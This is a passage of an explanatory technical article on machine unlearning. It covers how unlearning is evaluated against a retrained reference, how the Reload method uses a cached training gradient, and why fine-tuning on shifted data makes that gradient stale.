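# Unlearning after fine-tuning on shifted data, and why cached training gradients go stale

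## Removing training data from a model, and how success is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, but deleting the data from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives other reasons for unlearning, including the removal of copyrighted, outdated or dangerous material. Liu argues that removing private or copyrighted data may require proof that the model has unlearned it, while for outdated or dangerous material an edit that works well enough may do.

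Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to label X-ray images "fracture" or "no fracture". The classifier uses millions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to compute a probability for each label from the image. The *loss* measures how bad that output is. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The *gradient* of the loss contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on some images and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

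The loss over a set of images is the sum of the losses on each image, so the gradient over the set is also a sum, and one patient's scans contribute one part of it. The gradient also depends on the model's weights, so the same images give a different gradient once the weights change. Both facts matter for the methods in the next section, which save a gradient at the end of training.

A year later the hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images have a different contrast and grain, and the classifier makes more mistakes on them. A difference between the data a model was first trained on and the data it is later used or trained on is called a *distribution shift*. The hospital *fine-tunes* the classifier by continuing to train it from its existing weights on 2,000 scans from the new machine. Then a patient asks the hospital to delete their scans, 40 of which were among the 20,000 in the original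 training set.

### The retrained reference

The forty scans are the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence the hospital must remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, made up of 19,960 old scans and the 2,000 new ones.

The hospital could discard the model and train a new one from random weights without the forty scans. The new model is the *retrained reference*. Researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning because the patient's scans cannot have influenced it. Training also involves chance, in the random starting weights and the order of the images, so two retrainings give slightly different models. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, therefore define success over many runs. Unlearning succeeds if the models it produces follow the same distribution as retrained models, or an indistinguishable one. A competition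 at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 measured success this way. As Liu describes it, entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models, which the organisers compared with 512 retrained ones.

Retraining once may be practical, but retraining for every request usually isn't, because each request requires a full training run, however few examples it concerns. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) points out that organisations often collect requests and process them in batches, which can leave data in storage for months after the person asked for its removal. Most research looks for a short procedure that starts from the existing model and ends close to the reference, using less compute than retraining. Such *approximate* unlearning usually comes without a guarantee, so its success has to be measured.

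For those measurements to be fair, the reference must go through every stage that the deployed model went through. For the hospital, that means training from scratch on the 19,960 remaining old scans and then fine-tuning on the 2,000 new ones. If any of the patient's scans were also in the fine-tuning data, they must be left out there too. Skipping the fine-tuning saves time but can distort the comparison, because fine-tuning on new-machine images can make a model less accurate on old-machine images like the patient's. With invented figures, a reference that skips fine-tuning labels 36 of the patient's 40 scans correctly, while the full two-stage reference labels 32 correctly. An unlearned model that gets 36 right would seem perfect compared with the first reference, even though it gets four more right than the full one.

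Even a carefully built reference model is only one of several that the hospital could defend. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) avoids calling such a reference a gold standard, because it depends on one training recipe and the retain set may hold information correlated with the forget set. A later section discusses the harder question of whether staged training leaves any single right answer.

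Researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one because their models are small and retraining is the point of the experiment. A hospital that had the retrained model would simply deploy it. Before trusting a faster unlearning method with real requests, the hospital can pick a trial forget set, retrain once without it, and check how closely the method matches the retrained model. Even this may be infeasible for large language models, and Liu notes that developers often do not know how the retrained model would behave.

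### Forget accuracy, and why lower is not better

*Forget accuracy* is the share of forget-set examples that the model answers correctly. A lower score is not necessarily better, because a model that was never trained on the patient's scans can still read most of them correctly, for the same reason that it can read new patients' scans.

The two-stage reference gets 32 of the 40 scans right, or 80%. The deployed model gets 39 right before unlearning, 32 after one unlearning method, and 10 after another. The second method has failed, and its result is arguably worse than not unlearning at all. Guessing at random between two labels would get about 20 right, so a model that gets 10 is systematically reversing this patient's diagnoses. Anyone who tests it on those scans can tell that they were treated differently, and a future patient with similar bones may get the same reversed answers.

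Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* that making a model worse on the forget set differs from making it behave as if the examples were new to it. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and chose a random 1% of the training images to remove. The original model scored 100% on those images. The reference model, which had not trained on them, scored 94.22%, almost the same as its 94.34% on ordinary test images. This is expected because a random forget set is just more unseen data for the reference. If the hospital has no reference, it can therefore use the model's accuracy on comparable scans it never trained on as a rough substitute. This substitute is weaker for a single patient, whose scans resemble one another more than they resemble a random sample.

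The right accuracy on the forget set depends heavily on what the developer removes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) studies removing whole classes, where the reference model scores zero because it has never trained on those classes' labels.

| What the researchers removed | Data | Forget accuracy of the reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of images | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.2% | Mirlach and colleagues |
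| 100 images from one class | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.1% | Newatia and colleagues |
| Random 1% of images | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 61.5% | Mirlach and colleagues |
| One or more whole classes | Three image collections | 0% | *An Illusion of Unlearning?* |

Papers often report only the absolute gap to the reference, which doesn't show whether the result was too high or too low. Selective synaptic dampening, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, has missed in both directions. When Newatia and colleagues used it to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, forget accuracy missed the reference's 94.40% by an average of 75.65 points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must have collapsed. Mirlach and colleagues ran the same method with the same architecture, dataset and forget fraction, and forget accuracy stayed at 100%, so the method had removed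 nothing measurable. Different settings are the most likely cause, though neither team tested this.

Small gaps can also be misleading. The reference's 94.22% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so a method that scores one point higher or lower may be as close to the reference as a second retrained model would be. With forty scans, each image accounts for 2.5 points.

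### Accuracy on everything else

*Retain accuracy* is the share of retain-set examples that the model answers correctly. It is used to check whether the removal damaged the model's performance on the data it was meant to keep. It detects severe damage, as in the experiment by Newatia and colleagues, where the collapsed model had a retain accuracy of only 20%. It can miss milder harm, because a network that has memorised its training images continues to get them right. With the method that Mirlach and colleagues propose, retain accuracy was 99.37%, compared with 100% for the reference, but accuracy on new test images was 90.93%, compared with 94.34%. In a hospital, the drop in accuracy on new images is the one that would affect patients, so a report on unlearning should give test accuracy too.

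### Membership inference attacks

A *membership inference attack* uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about images they trained on, and the attack exploits that difference. Mirlach and colleagues use a version that divides the model's probability for the correct label by the average from four other models trained without the forget set. An unusually high ratio suggests membership.

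Researchers often sum up such an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack ranks a random forget-set example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the AUC was 60.11% for the original model and 49.98% for the reference. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the original model memorised far more than it generalised, its AUC was 87.77%.

An attack AUC below 50% doesn't mean better unlearning, because an attacker can reverse the guesses. In the same comparison, AMUN, which trains on deliberately misleading versions of the images, lowered forget accuracy to 87.85% and the AUC to 44.17%. Reversing the guesses gives an AUC of 55.83%. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* includes the same warning about attack scores below chance.

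*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets the target as the attack's success rate on the reference model, which is not always 50%. When Newatia and colleagues removed 100 images of a single CIFAR-100 class, for example, the attack's success rate on the reference model was 0.83, although that model had never trained on those images. Presumably the attack detected what the images had in common. Forty scans of one patient could easily produce the same effect.

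Averages can also hide individuals whom an attacker could easily identify. U-LiRA is a stronger test that works example by example. The tester trains many extra models, half with a given example and half without, runs the same unlearning procedure on each, and learns what the outputs look like in either case. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) applied this test to single images deleted from CIFAR-100. SalUn, an established method, had a forget accuracy of 74.9%, fairly close to the reference's 69.5%, but U-LiRA distinguished it from the reference with an AUC of 89.45%. The paper's own method was further from the reference on forget accuracy, at 95.6%, but had an AUC of only 55.1%.

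They conclude that forget accuracy is a poor proxy for forgetting, and the SalUn result supports this. Their own result is harder to accept as a success, because the same accuracies imply that an attacker who ignored confidence and only checked whether each answer was correct would reach an AUC of about 63%. A low attack score means that one attack failed, but a cruder one may still work.

### Divergence between outputs

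Accuracy depends only on the top label, while the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares all the probabilities that two models give for the same image. For a reference model with probabilities p and an unlearned model with probabilities q, it is the sum over the labels of p·log(p/q). It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

If the reference model gives one of the patient's scans a 70% chance of a fracture, an unlearned model that also gives 70% has a divergence of zero. One that gives 99% has a divergence of 0.78, although both models return the label "fracture" and count as equally accurate. Membership attacks test for this leftover certainty. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the figure to 0.31, so Newatia and colleagues use a symmetric version and average it separately over the forget set and the retain set. Mirlach and colleagues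 describe a small divergence from the reference on the forget set as the ideal aim of unlearning, but nobody can pursue it directly without the reference model.

Many papers compress the results into one number. *CoUn* (2025) averages the absolute gaps to the reference in retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and attack success. Such an average is convenient for ranking methods but risky for judging a removal. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mirlach and colleagues, a similar average was 3.88 for the original model, which had undergone no unlearning, and 3.94 for AMUN, which had overshot. The average could not distinguish a model that still carried the forget set's full influence from one in which the removal had left visible traces.

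Evaluations should also report an unlearning method's running time as a fraction of the time retraining would take. In one test by Newatia and colleagues, Fisher forgetting, which alters weights according to estimates of their importance, took 1.83 times as long as retraining. If unlearning would take that long, the hospital should retrain instead.

### Two orders of events

The hospital had already fine-tuned the model on 2,000 new scans when it received the request to remove forty old ones. Fine-tuning had changed the weights, mixing the old scans' contribution with later changes. Any record saved at the end of the original training is therefore out of date, because it describes the model before fine-tuning.

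If the request had come before the new machine, the hospital would have unlearned first and fine-tuned the cleaned model later. Even if the removal worked well at first, training on new scans may happen to restore what the hospital took out. Researchers call this *relearning*. A check on the day of the removal cannot detect it, so the hospital has to measure again after fine-tuning.

Vahedifar and colleagues describe two hazards in a robotic system that learns from one surgeon after another and must remove a patient's influence months later. By then, several later tasks may have reused the weights that the patient's data shaped. Each removal also changes the starting point for the next round of learning, and that learning may reactivate what the removal suppressed.

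Whether the hospital removes the patient's forty scans before or after fine-tuning, the finished model is judged against one trained on the old scans without those forty and then fine-tuned on the new ones.

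## How unlearning with a cached gradient works

Most unlearning methods use the forget set itself to work out how to change the model. *Shadow Unlearning* (2026) calls this a privacy paradox, because whoever processes a deletion request needs access to data that nobody should be able to see any more. While the request is pending, a thief or a curious employee could get at the patient's scans.

Newatia and colleagues distinguish dataset risk, which comes from storing the scans, from model risk, which comes from what someone could extract from a model trained on them. Both accumulate over time. Their method, Reload, presented at ICLR in April 2026, aims to end the dataset risk immediately. The hospital deletes the forty scans on the day of the request and unlearns them later, using only the model, the retain set and a record saved at the end of training. They call this *partially-blind* unlearning.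 The model risk lasts until the unlearning is finished, so the hospital still has a reason to unlearn the scans quickly. The GDPR lets organisations keep data temporarily for unlearning, and the researchers hope that methods like Reload will make stricter deadlines feasible.

A hospital needs some record of the deleted scans to know how to undo their influence. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves a related limit. If an operator no longer has the retain set but has to serve many deletion requests, the trained model itself must hold enough information about the data to recover the retrained models.

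Reload keeps a record called the *cached gradient*, which is the gradient of the loss summed over the whole training set, saved at the end of training. *Unlearning Tabular Data Without a "Forget Set"* (2024) presented an earlier version of the method for tabular data, such as census records.

Suppose for now that the patient's request arrives before the hospital has fine-tuned its model on images from the new machine. The training set is then the 20,000 old scans, and the retain set is the 19,960 that remain.

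### Recovering a gradient by subtraction

Call the whole training set D, the forget set F and the retain set R. Every example in D belongs to either F or R, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇L(D) = ∇L(F) + ∇L(R)

and therefore

∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(R).

When training ends, the hospital adds up the gradients for all 20,000 scans and saves the total. After deleting the patient's scans, it adds up the gradients for the remaining 19,960 and subtracts that sum from the saved total. The result is the gradient for the 40 deleted scans.

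This gradient is useful because it gives the direction in which the loss on those forty scans rises fastest. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) proves that, when the remaining error has to be very small, an algorithm that uses such gradients can unlearn more efficiently than any gradient-based method that ignores the forget set. The proof covers strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't shaped like that, so the result is encouraging for the hospital but doesn't guarantee the same improvement.

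The subtraction is exact only if, among other conditions, the hospital uses summed losses, whereas training software usually averages them. If the training set has N examples and the forget set has n, subtracting the average retain-set gradient from the average full-set gradient gives n/N times the difference between the average forget-set and retain-set gradients, instead of the summed forget-set gradient. With forty scans out of 20,000, n/N is 1/500. The hospital can correct this by multiplying the full-set average by 20,000 and the retain-set average by 19,960 before subtracting.

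Each example's loss must also be independent of the other examples. *Batch normalisation*, a common component of image classifiers, breaks this condition. It rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and variance of all the images in a batch, so removing the patient's scans changes the gradients of the other scans in their batches. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but call it negligible, citing Reload's good results on ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation. This evidence is indirect, because they don't report how far the recovered gradient was from the true one. The hospital could avoid the problem by computing both gradients with the fixed averages that the network stores for use after training. It should also switch off random cropping and similar effects, or the retained scans will not cancel exactly. The team leaves open how well Reload works on models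 trained with losses that compare examples with one another.

Finally, both gradients must be computed at the same weights. The hospital computes one when training ends and the other when a request arrives, perhaps a year later. The subtraction works only if the model hasn't changed in between. After fine-tuning, the difference is no longer the gradient of the forty scans, as the next section explains.

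The cached gradient would be a poor substitute for the deleted scans if someone could rebuild the scans from it. Researchers have reconstructed images from gradients, but Newatia and colleagues point out that the attacker must know how many images contributed, or assume that no two share a label, and that most of the results are unrecognisable. This is reassuring for a sum over 20,000 scans, but less so after a deletion. Someone who stole the cache, the old model and the retain set could do the same subtraction as the hospital and isolate the gradient of the forty deleted scans, or of a single scan if the request concerned only one. The hospital should therefore delete the cache and the old model once the unlearning is finished.

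### From the gradient to an unlearned model

Reload begins with one step of *gradient ascent*, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

θ′ = θ* + η(∇L(D) − ∇L(R))

Here θ* is the weights at the end of training and η is the step size. Reload takes only one step because the cached gradient does not describe the weights after they have moved. Newatia and colleagues also tried several steps, and found that they did not improve forgetting and could reduce accuracy on the retain set more than one step did.

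A single step changes most weights only slightly. The team argues that this can't remove everything, because a small share of the weights holds a disproportionate amount of information about the forget set. Reload therefore resets some weights completely. To choose them, it computes a *knowledge value* for each weight:

KV = (|∇L(D) − ∇L(R)| + ε) / (|∇L(D)| + ε)

The gradients are the entries for that one weight. The numerator is the size of the forget-set gradient, the denominator is the size of the cached gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Reload re-initialises the weights with the *lowest* knowledge values, usually by giving them random numbers like those a network has before training. In the standard tests on image classifiers, it reset the lowest tenth of the weights.

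The following example uses invented gradients for three weights, with ε = 0.01.

| Weight | Cached gradient | Retain-set gradient | Forget-set gradient (the difference) | Knowledge value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.98 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.60 |

With η = 0.1, the ascent step raises A by 0.01, raises B by 0.1 and lowers C by 0.06. If Reload then resets the lowest third, it resets A, which the ascent step moved least.

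Other methods do the reverse. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concentrates the unlearning on weights with large forget-set gradients and leaves the rest alone, so it would pick B. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) uses a ratio that resembles the knowledge value. The ratio compares a weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for all the training data, using squared gradients to measure importance. The method shrinks the weights for which the ratio is large.

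Newatia and colleagues justify their choice by noting that training adjusts a weight until further changes no longer reduce the loss. They reason that if the forget-set gradient is small compared with the cached gradient, the weight already fits the forget set well and so carries much of the information about it. A relatively large forget-set gradient suggests that the weight fits those examples badly.

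However, a weight with no effect on the forty scans would also have a forget-set gradient of zero, so a low knowledge value can mean either that the weight fits the scans closely or that it has nothing to do with them. The team tested variants that rescaled the gradients, compared their directions or left out the ascent step. They did not report a version that reset the weights with the highest values, or a random tenth of the weights, which would have shown whether choosing the lowest ones matters.

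After the reset, Reload fine-tunes the model on the retain set until the loss stops improving. The reset weights learn new values from data that excludes the patient's scans. This stage needs the whole retain set. In a CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning on only a random 10% of it gave a retain accuracy of 32% and a forget accuracy 11.44 points away from the retrained reference. Using the whole set raised retain accuracy to 99.99% and reduced the difference in forget accuracy to 1.62 points.

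They also looked at how each stage of unlearning the digit 8 changed a classifier of photographed house numbers. After the ascent step, the model still labelled an image of an 8 correctly, but with less certainty. After the reset, it labelled the same image as a 2. In a separate training run, the reset made the model label everything as an 8 until fine-tuning restored the other digits and stopped it from predicting 8. The reset therefore seems mainly to disrupt the network's existing behaviour, while fine-tuning determines what replaces it.

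### When the cached gradient is close to zero

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero. If the hospital's model had converged exactly, the cached gradient would be zero for every weight, and the ascent step would become

θ′ = θ* − η∇L(R).

This is an ordinary training step on the retain set. It still raises the loss on the forget set, at least if the step is small, because the two sets' gradients now cancel, so lowering one loss raises the other. But the hospital could have taken this step without caching anything.

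Newatia and colleagues correctly point out that at convergence, a total gradient of zero doesn't mean that the gradient on a subset is zero, so the ascent step can still change the weights. They also correctly note that the denominator of every knowledge value shrinks to ε, which scales all the values equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. It follows that the ranking then depends only on the retain-set gradient, and that Reload resets the weights for which this gradient is smallest.

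Training usually stops a little short of a minimum. Many developers also add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the gradient of the data loss from reaching zero. The cached gradient of a well-trained model is therefore small but may still contain some information. If a network labels every training image with near certainty, its gradient on each individual image is small too, so the ascent step does little unless η is large.

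The test without the ascent step gives some idea of how much that step contributes. The task was to undo the effect of corrupted training images when only some of them had been identified. The team reports that Reload corrected the model less well without ascent. It lost 3.28 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.84 for the full method, but this difference means little because the standard deviations were about 2.5 points. None of the reported tests replaces the cached gradient with zeros, which would be the simplest way to find out what caching it achieves.

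### Results on models that were not fine-tuned afterwards

In the main experiment, Newatia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and removed a random 10% of the training images, repeating this with ten random seeds. The retrained reference had a forget accuracy of 74.89%. Reload came within 0.30 points of it on average, while the eight other methods missed it by 13 to 74 points.

| Method | What it does | Gap in forget accuracy (points) | Time, as a share of retraining |
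|---|---|---|---|
| Reload | Ascent step, reset of chosen weights, fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| SalUn | Trains selected weights on random labels for the forget set | 13.14 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set | 16.46 | 0.27 |
| EU-k | Resets the last few layers and retrains only those | 17.93 | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 18.77 | Under 0.01 |
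| Fisher forgetting | Alters weights according to their importance | 22.99 | 1.78 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Shrinks weights important to the forget set | 74.17 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning alone left a gap of more than 16 points, so the reset probably accounts for much of Reload's advantage. EU-k also resets weights, and its much larger gap suggests that the choice of weights matters. But EU-k keeps all the earlier layers fixed, which may also contribute to its gap.

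The accuracy gap is the most dependable figure in this experiment. The team also states that Reload had the lowest KL divergence from the reference on the forget set, but its results list 1.23 for Reload and 0.55 for SalUn. SalUn's figure and standard deviation are identical to those listed for CIFAR-10, and its gap in attack success is listed as 7.39, though success can't exceed 1. Fisher forgetting has the same two anomalies. These entries are probably copying errors, and they leave it unclear which method came closest on either measure.

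Reload's lead was smaller or absent elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning had a gap of 1.45 points from the reference, and Reload had a gap of 1.83. When the team removed 30% of CIFAR-100 from VGG16-BN, another image classifier, Reload's gap was 8.94 points and SalUn's was 3.28. In that test, Reload's retain accuracy fell to 89%, and Reload took 60% as long as retraining. Reload had the smallest gap in the test on 100 images of one CIFAR-100 class, which is closer to the hospital's case. Its gap there was 3.44 points, and the next best method, Fisher forgetting, had a gap of 10.72.

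Tuning may explain part of the difference between methods. Reload has four main settings: the share of weights to reset, how to reset them, and the step sizes for ascent and fine-tuning. Newatia and colleagues chose these with an automated search, but describe no such search for the competing methods in these image tests. Fan and colleagues reported that SalUn came within 0.2% of retraining on CIFAR-10, probably averaged over several measures, whereas the Reload team measured a gap of 3.68 points in forget accuracy alone. A hospital that wanted to use Reload would have to tune it on its own model, comparing the results with a trial retraining.

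The team also adapted Reload to language models, but without a cached gradient, because computing and storing one for a large model would take too much compute and storage. Instead, the operator writes prompts about the subject to be removed and collects the model's answers. A second language model turns these answers into fuller prompts, and the gradient on the first model's replies to them replaces the forget-set gradient. A small sample of retained text, the *repair set*, replaces the retain set. The team acknowledges that this version weakens the privacy benefit, because the operator has to know what the model is supposed to forget.

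They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model fine-tuned on biographies of invented authors. A statistical test compared the unlearned model with one trained without the chosen authors, and a p-value above 0.05 meant that the test detected no difference. When the team removed 1% of the authors, the p-value rose from 0.003 before unlearning to 0.40, and the model's general usefulness improved by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also passed the test after the removal of 5% or 10% of the authors, with p-values of 0.55 and 0.70, but its usefulness fell by 0.29 and 0.34. The team suspects that the repair set was too small, but did not test this explanation with a larger one. Limited computing power restricted the set to at most 195 examples, fewer than the prompts in either of the two larger removals.

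For image classifiers, the cached gradient takes up as much space as the model because it has one number per weight. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its cache occupies roughly 45 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per number. For a model with seven billion weights, it would be 28 gigabytes. Newatia and colleagues halved the space by storing each number in 16 bits and converting it back before use. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the results were the same to every digit reported, with a forget-accuracy gap of 0.46 points in both cases. Rounding may have little effect on Reload, but the results would also match if the cached gradient were so close to zero that it hardly affected them.

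In this test and the other image-classifier tests described so far, the model still had the same weights as when the team saved the gradient.

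## Why fine-tuning makes the cached gradient wrong

By the time the patient asks for deletion, the hospital has fine-tuned its classifier on 2,000 scans from the new X-ray machine. It can compute the retain-set gradient for the current model, but the cached gradient comes from the model before fine-tuning. Newatia and colleagues note that large weight changes during fine-tuning could make the cached gradient less accurate. They don't derive the size or direction of the error, but both follow from a few lines of algebra.

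### The error in the subtraction

Let θ₀ be the weights when the hospital cached the gradient, and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The change, Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, is the *parameter drift*. D is still the 20,000 old scans, and F is still the patient's forty. R here is the 19,960 old scans left after removing F. It excludes the new scans because the cached gradient covers only old ones.

The hospital wants ∇L(F; θ₁), the forget-set gradient at the current weights. With the cached gradient, it computes this instead:

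∇L(D; θ₀) − ∇L(R; θ₁)

Since ∇L(R; θ₁) equals ∇L(D; θ₁) − ∇L(F; θ₁), the result is

∇L(F; θ₁) + [∇L(D; θ₀) − ∇L(D; θ₁)].

The first term is the gradient the hospital wants. The bracketed term is the error, which is the old full-dataset gradient minus the new one. A *stale gradient* is one computed at earlier weights but used as if it had been computed at the current ones. Using one here adds the change in the gradient over all 20,000 scans to an estimate that should involve only forty.

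The *Hessian* shows roughly how large that change is. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and the Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i rises as weight j rises. Where the entries are large, the loss curves sharply and a small movement changes the gradient a lot. Multiplying the table by the drift gives the approximate change in the gradient, so

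error ≈ −HΔ,

where H is the Hessian of the summed loss over D. The approximation is good for a short drift and exact for a quadratic loss. The hospital can't simply write out H and subtract the error, because the table for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights would have about 121 trillion entries. Correcting old gradients with cheaper estimates of curvature is the subject of a later section.

Reload's ascent step adds η times the estimate to the weights, so it also adds about −ηHΔ. If the loss on the old scans curves upwards along the drift, as it normally does near the end of training, this extra movement points partly back towards θ₀. The step therefore undoes some of the fine-tuning and moves the model back towards weights that the hospital reached by training on the patient's scans.

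The effect is easiest to see when the cached gradient is close to zero, because the ascent step is then just a training step on the retained old scans. Before fine-tuning, that step raised the loss on the forget set because the gradients on the retained and forget sets cancelled, but after fine-tuning they no longer cancel. Training on the new machine's images has probably made the model worse at reading all the old scans, including the patient's forty, so a step that improves it on the other 19,960 may well improve it on those forty too.

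The hospital would make a second mistake if it subtracted the gradient over its whole current retain set, including the 2,000 new scans. The cached gradient doesn't include those scans, so their gradient would not cancel.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and each training example is a point on a line. The loss on an example is half the squared distance between w and the point, so the gradient is w minus the point. The retain set has 90 points at 0, and the forget set has 10 points at 1. The summed loss is lowest at the average of all the points, so training ends at w = 0.1. At that weight, the retain set's gradient is 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the forget set's gradient is 10 × (0.1 − 1) = −9. The developer caches their sum, which is 0.

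Fine-tuning then moves the weight a third of the way to −0.5, ending at −0.1. The reference model is retrained without the points at 1, so its first stage ends at 0. Fine-tuning also moves its weight a third of the way to −0.5, ending at −0.167. Correct unlearning should therefore lower the weight from −0.1 to −0.167.

At −0.1, the true forget-set gradient is 10 × (−0.1 − 1) = −11. The retain-set gradient is 90 × (−0.1) = −9, so subtracting it from the cached 0 gives an estimate of +9. This is too high by 20, which equals −HΔ because the Hessian H is 100 (1 per point) and the drift Δ is −0.2.

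With a step size of 0.00606, an ascent step along the true gradient moves the weight to −0.167, the reference value. The stale estimate moves it in the wrong direction, to −0.045. This increases the weight's distance from the reference from 0.067 to 0.121. The summed loss on the forget points falls from 6.05 to 5.46, so the model fits them better than it did before unlearning.

The outcome depends on how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved the weight.

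| Weight when the request arrives | True forget-set gradient | Error | Stale estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no fine-tuning) | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.05 | −9.5 | +5 | −4.5 |
| 0 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −11 | +20 | +9 |
| 0.3 | −7 | −20 | −27 |

A short drift only weakens the estimate. At 0 the estimate is zero, and beyond 0 it has the wrong sign. In the last row, fine-tuning has moved the weight towards the forget points, and the estimate has the right sign but is almost four times too large.

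Most of the error comes from combining gradients computed at two different weights. If the developer had kept a copy of the old model, it could have computed the retain-set gradient at the old weight, 0.1, and subtracted it from the cached gradient to get −9. This result is also out of date, but its only error is the change in the gradient of the ten forget points. The same ascent step would take the weight to −0.155, close to the reference. However, the hospital would also have to keep and protect the old model.

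### How much drift is too much

A loss is *smooth* if its gradient can't change faster than some fixed rate, β, as the weights move. If the summed loss over D is smooth, then

‖error‖ ≤ β‖Δ‖,

where the bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The error is at most the smoothness constant times the distance moved.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a version of this bound that adds up the distance moved at each training step to show how far a language model can move before a score measured at one checkpoint might change sign. The paper warns that the bound may fail when the objective changes, as it can in reinforcement learning, where the training data change along with the model. This problem doesn't arise here because the hospital's old scans don't change.

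If the cached gradient's error is smaller in norm than the true forget-set gradient, it can't cancel or reverse that gradient, and a small enough ascent step will still raise the loss on the forget set. The error is at most β‖Δ‖, so it is enough that β‖Δ‖ < ‖∇L(F; θ₁)‖. In the example, β is 100 and the drift is 0.2, so β‖Δ‖ is 20. This is well above the true gradient's norm of 11, so the condition isn't met.

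For a real network, the test is more useful for explanation than for calculation. Nobody knows β exactly, and it is the sharpest curvature in any direction, while the error depends on the curvature along the drift. In many networks, the gradient of the loss also jumps at some points, so there may be no finite β.

The size of the forget set matters more. The error is a sum of gradient changes over every scan in D, while the gradient the hospital wants is a sum over F alone. Suppose fine-tuning changes the average gradient per old scan by δ, and the average gradient per forget-set scan has length g. The error is then 20,000δ and the true gradient is 40g, a ratio of 500δ/g. The error is therefore as large as the true gradient when δ is only 0.2% of g. Averaging instead of summing doesn't help, because it divides both by the same number.

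In the one-weight model, forty points at 1 and 19,960 at 0 would give a trained weight of 0.002. A downward drift of 0.002 would then reduce the stale estimate to zero, whereas the smaller example required a drift of 0.1. In a test that removes a random 10% of the training data, the average gradient could change by 10% of g before the error matched the signal, which is fifty times the change the hospital could tolerate. A cached gradient that was still accurate enough after fine-tuning in that test might therefore be too inaccurate for removing one patient's data.

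### The effect on knowledge values

Reload uses the same subtraction again to choose which weights to reset, so the error enters the numerator of every knowledge value. The cached gradient in the denominator is also out of date.

The invented figures below use the three weights from the previous section's example, again with ε = 0.01. The true forget-set gradients are unchanged, but fine-tuning has changed the gradient over the full dataset.

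| Weight | Cached gradient | Current full gradient | Current retain-set gradient | True forget-set gradient | Stale estimate | Correct knowledge value | Stale knowledge value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Reload would reset A if it used current gradients, but with the stale one it resets B, where the error happens to cancel the forget-set gradient exactly. Because of this cancellation, the ascent step also does not change B, although B should have changed most.

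If the cached gradient is close to zero, Reload now resets the weights where fine-tuning least disturbed the model's fit to the retained old scans. When the forget set is small, this choice of weights depends very little on the patient's data.

Reload's last stage, fine-tuning on the retain set, may repair some of the damage from the wrong choice, so it is unclear how much the final model would be harmed. This stage could also hide a failure of the first two stages if the evaluation measured only accuracy.

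### How quickly saved gradients age during training

Researchers had run into stale gradients earlier, while trying to speed up training. Ordinary training computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, so the result varies from batch to batch. *Stochastic variance reduced gradient* (SVRG) tries to remove some of this noise with a saved gradient. At intervals, usually once per pass through the data, or *epoch*, it saves a copy of the weights, w₀, and the average gradient over the whole dataset. Each later step then uses

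(batch gradient at w) − (batch gradient at w₀) + (saved full gradient at w₀).

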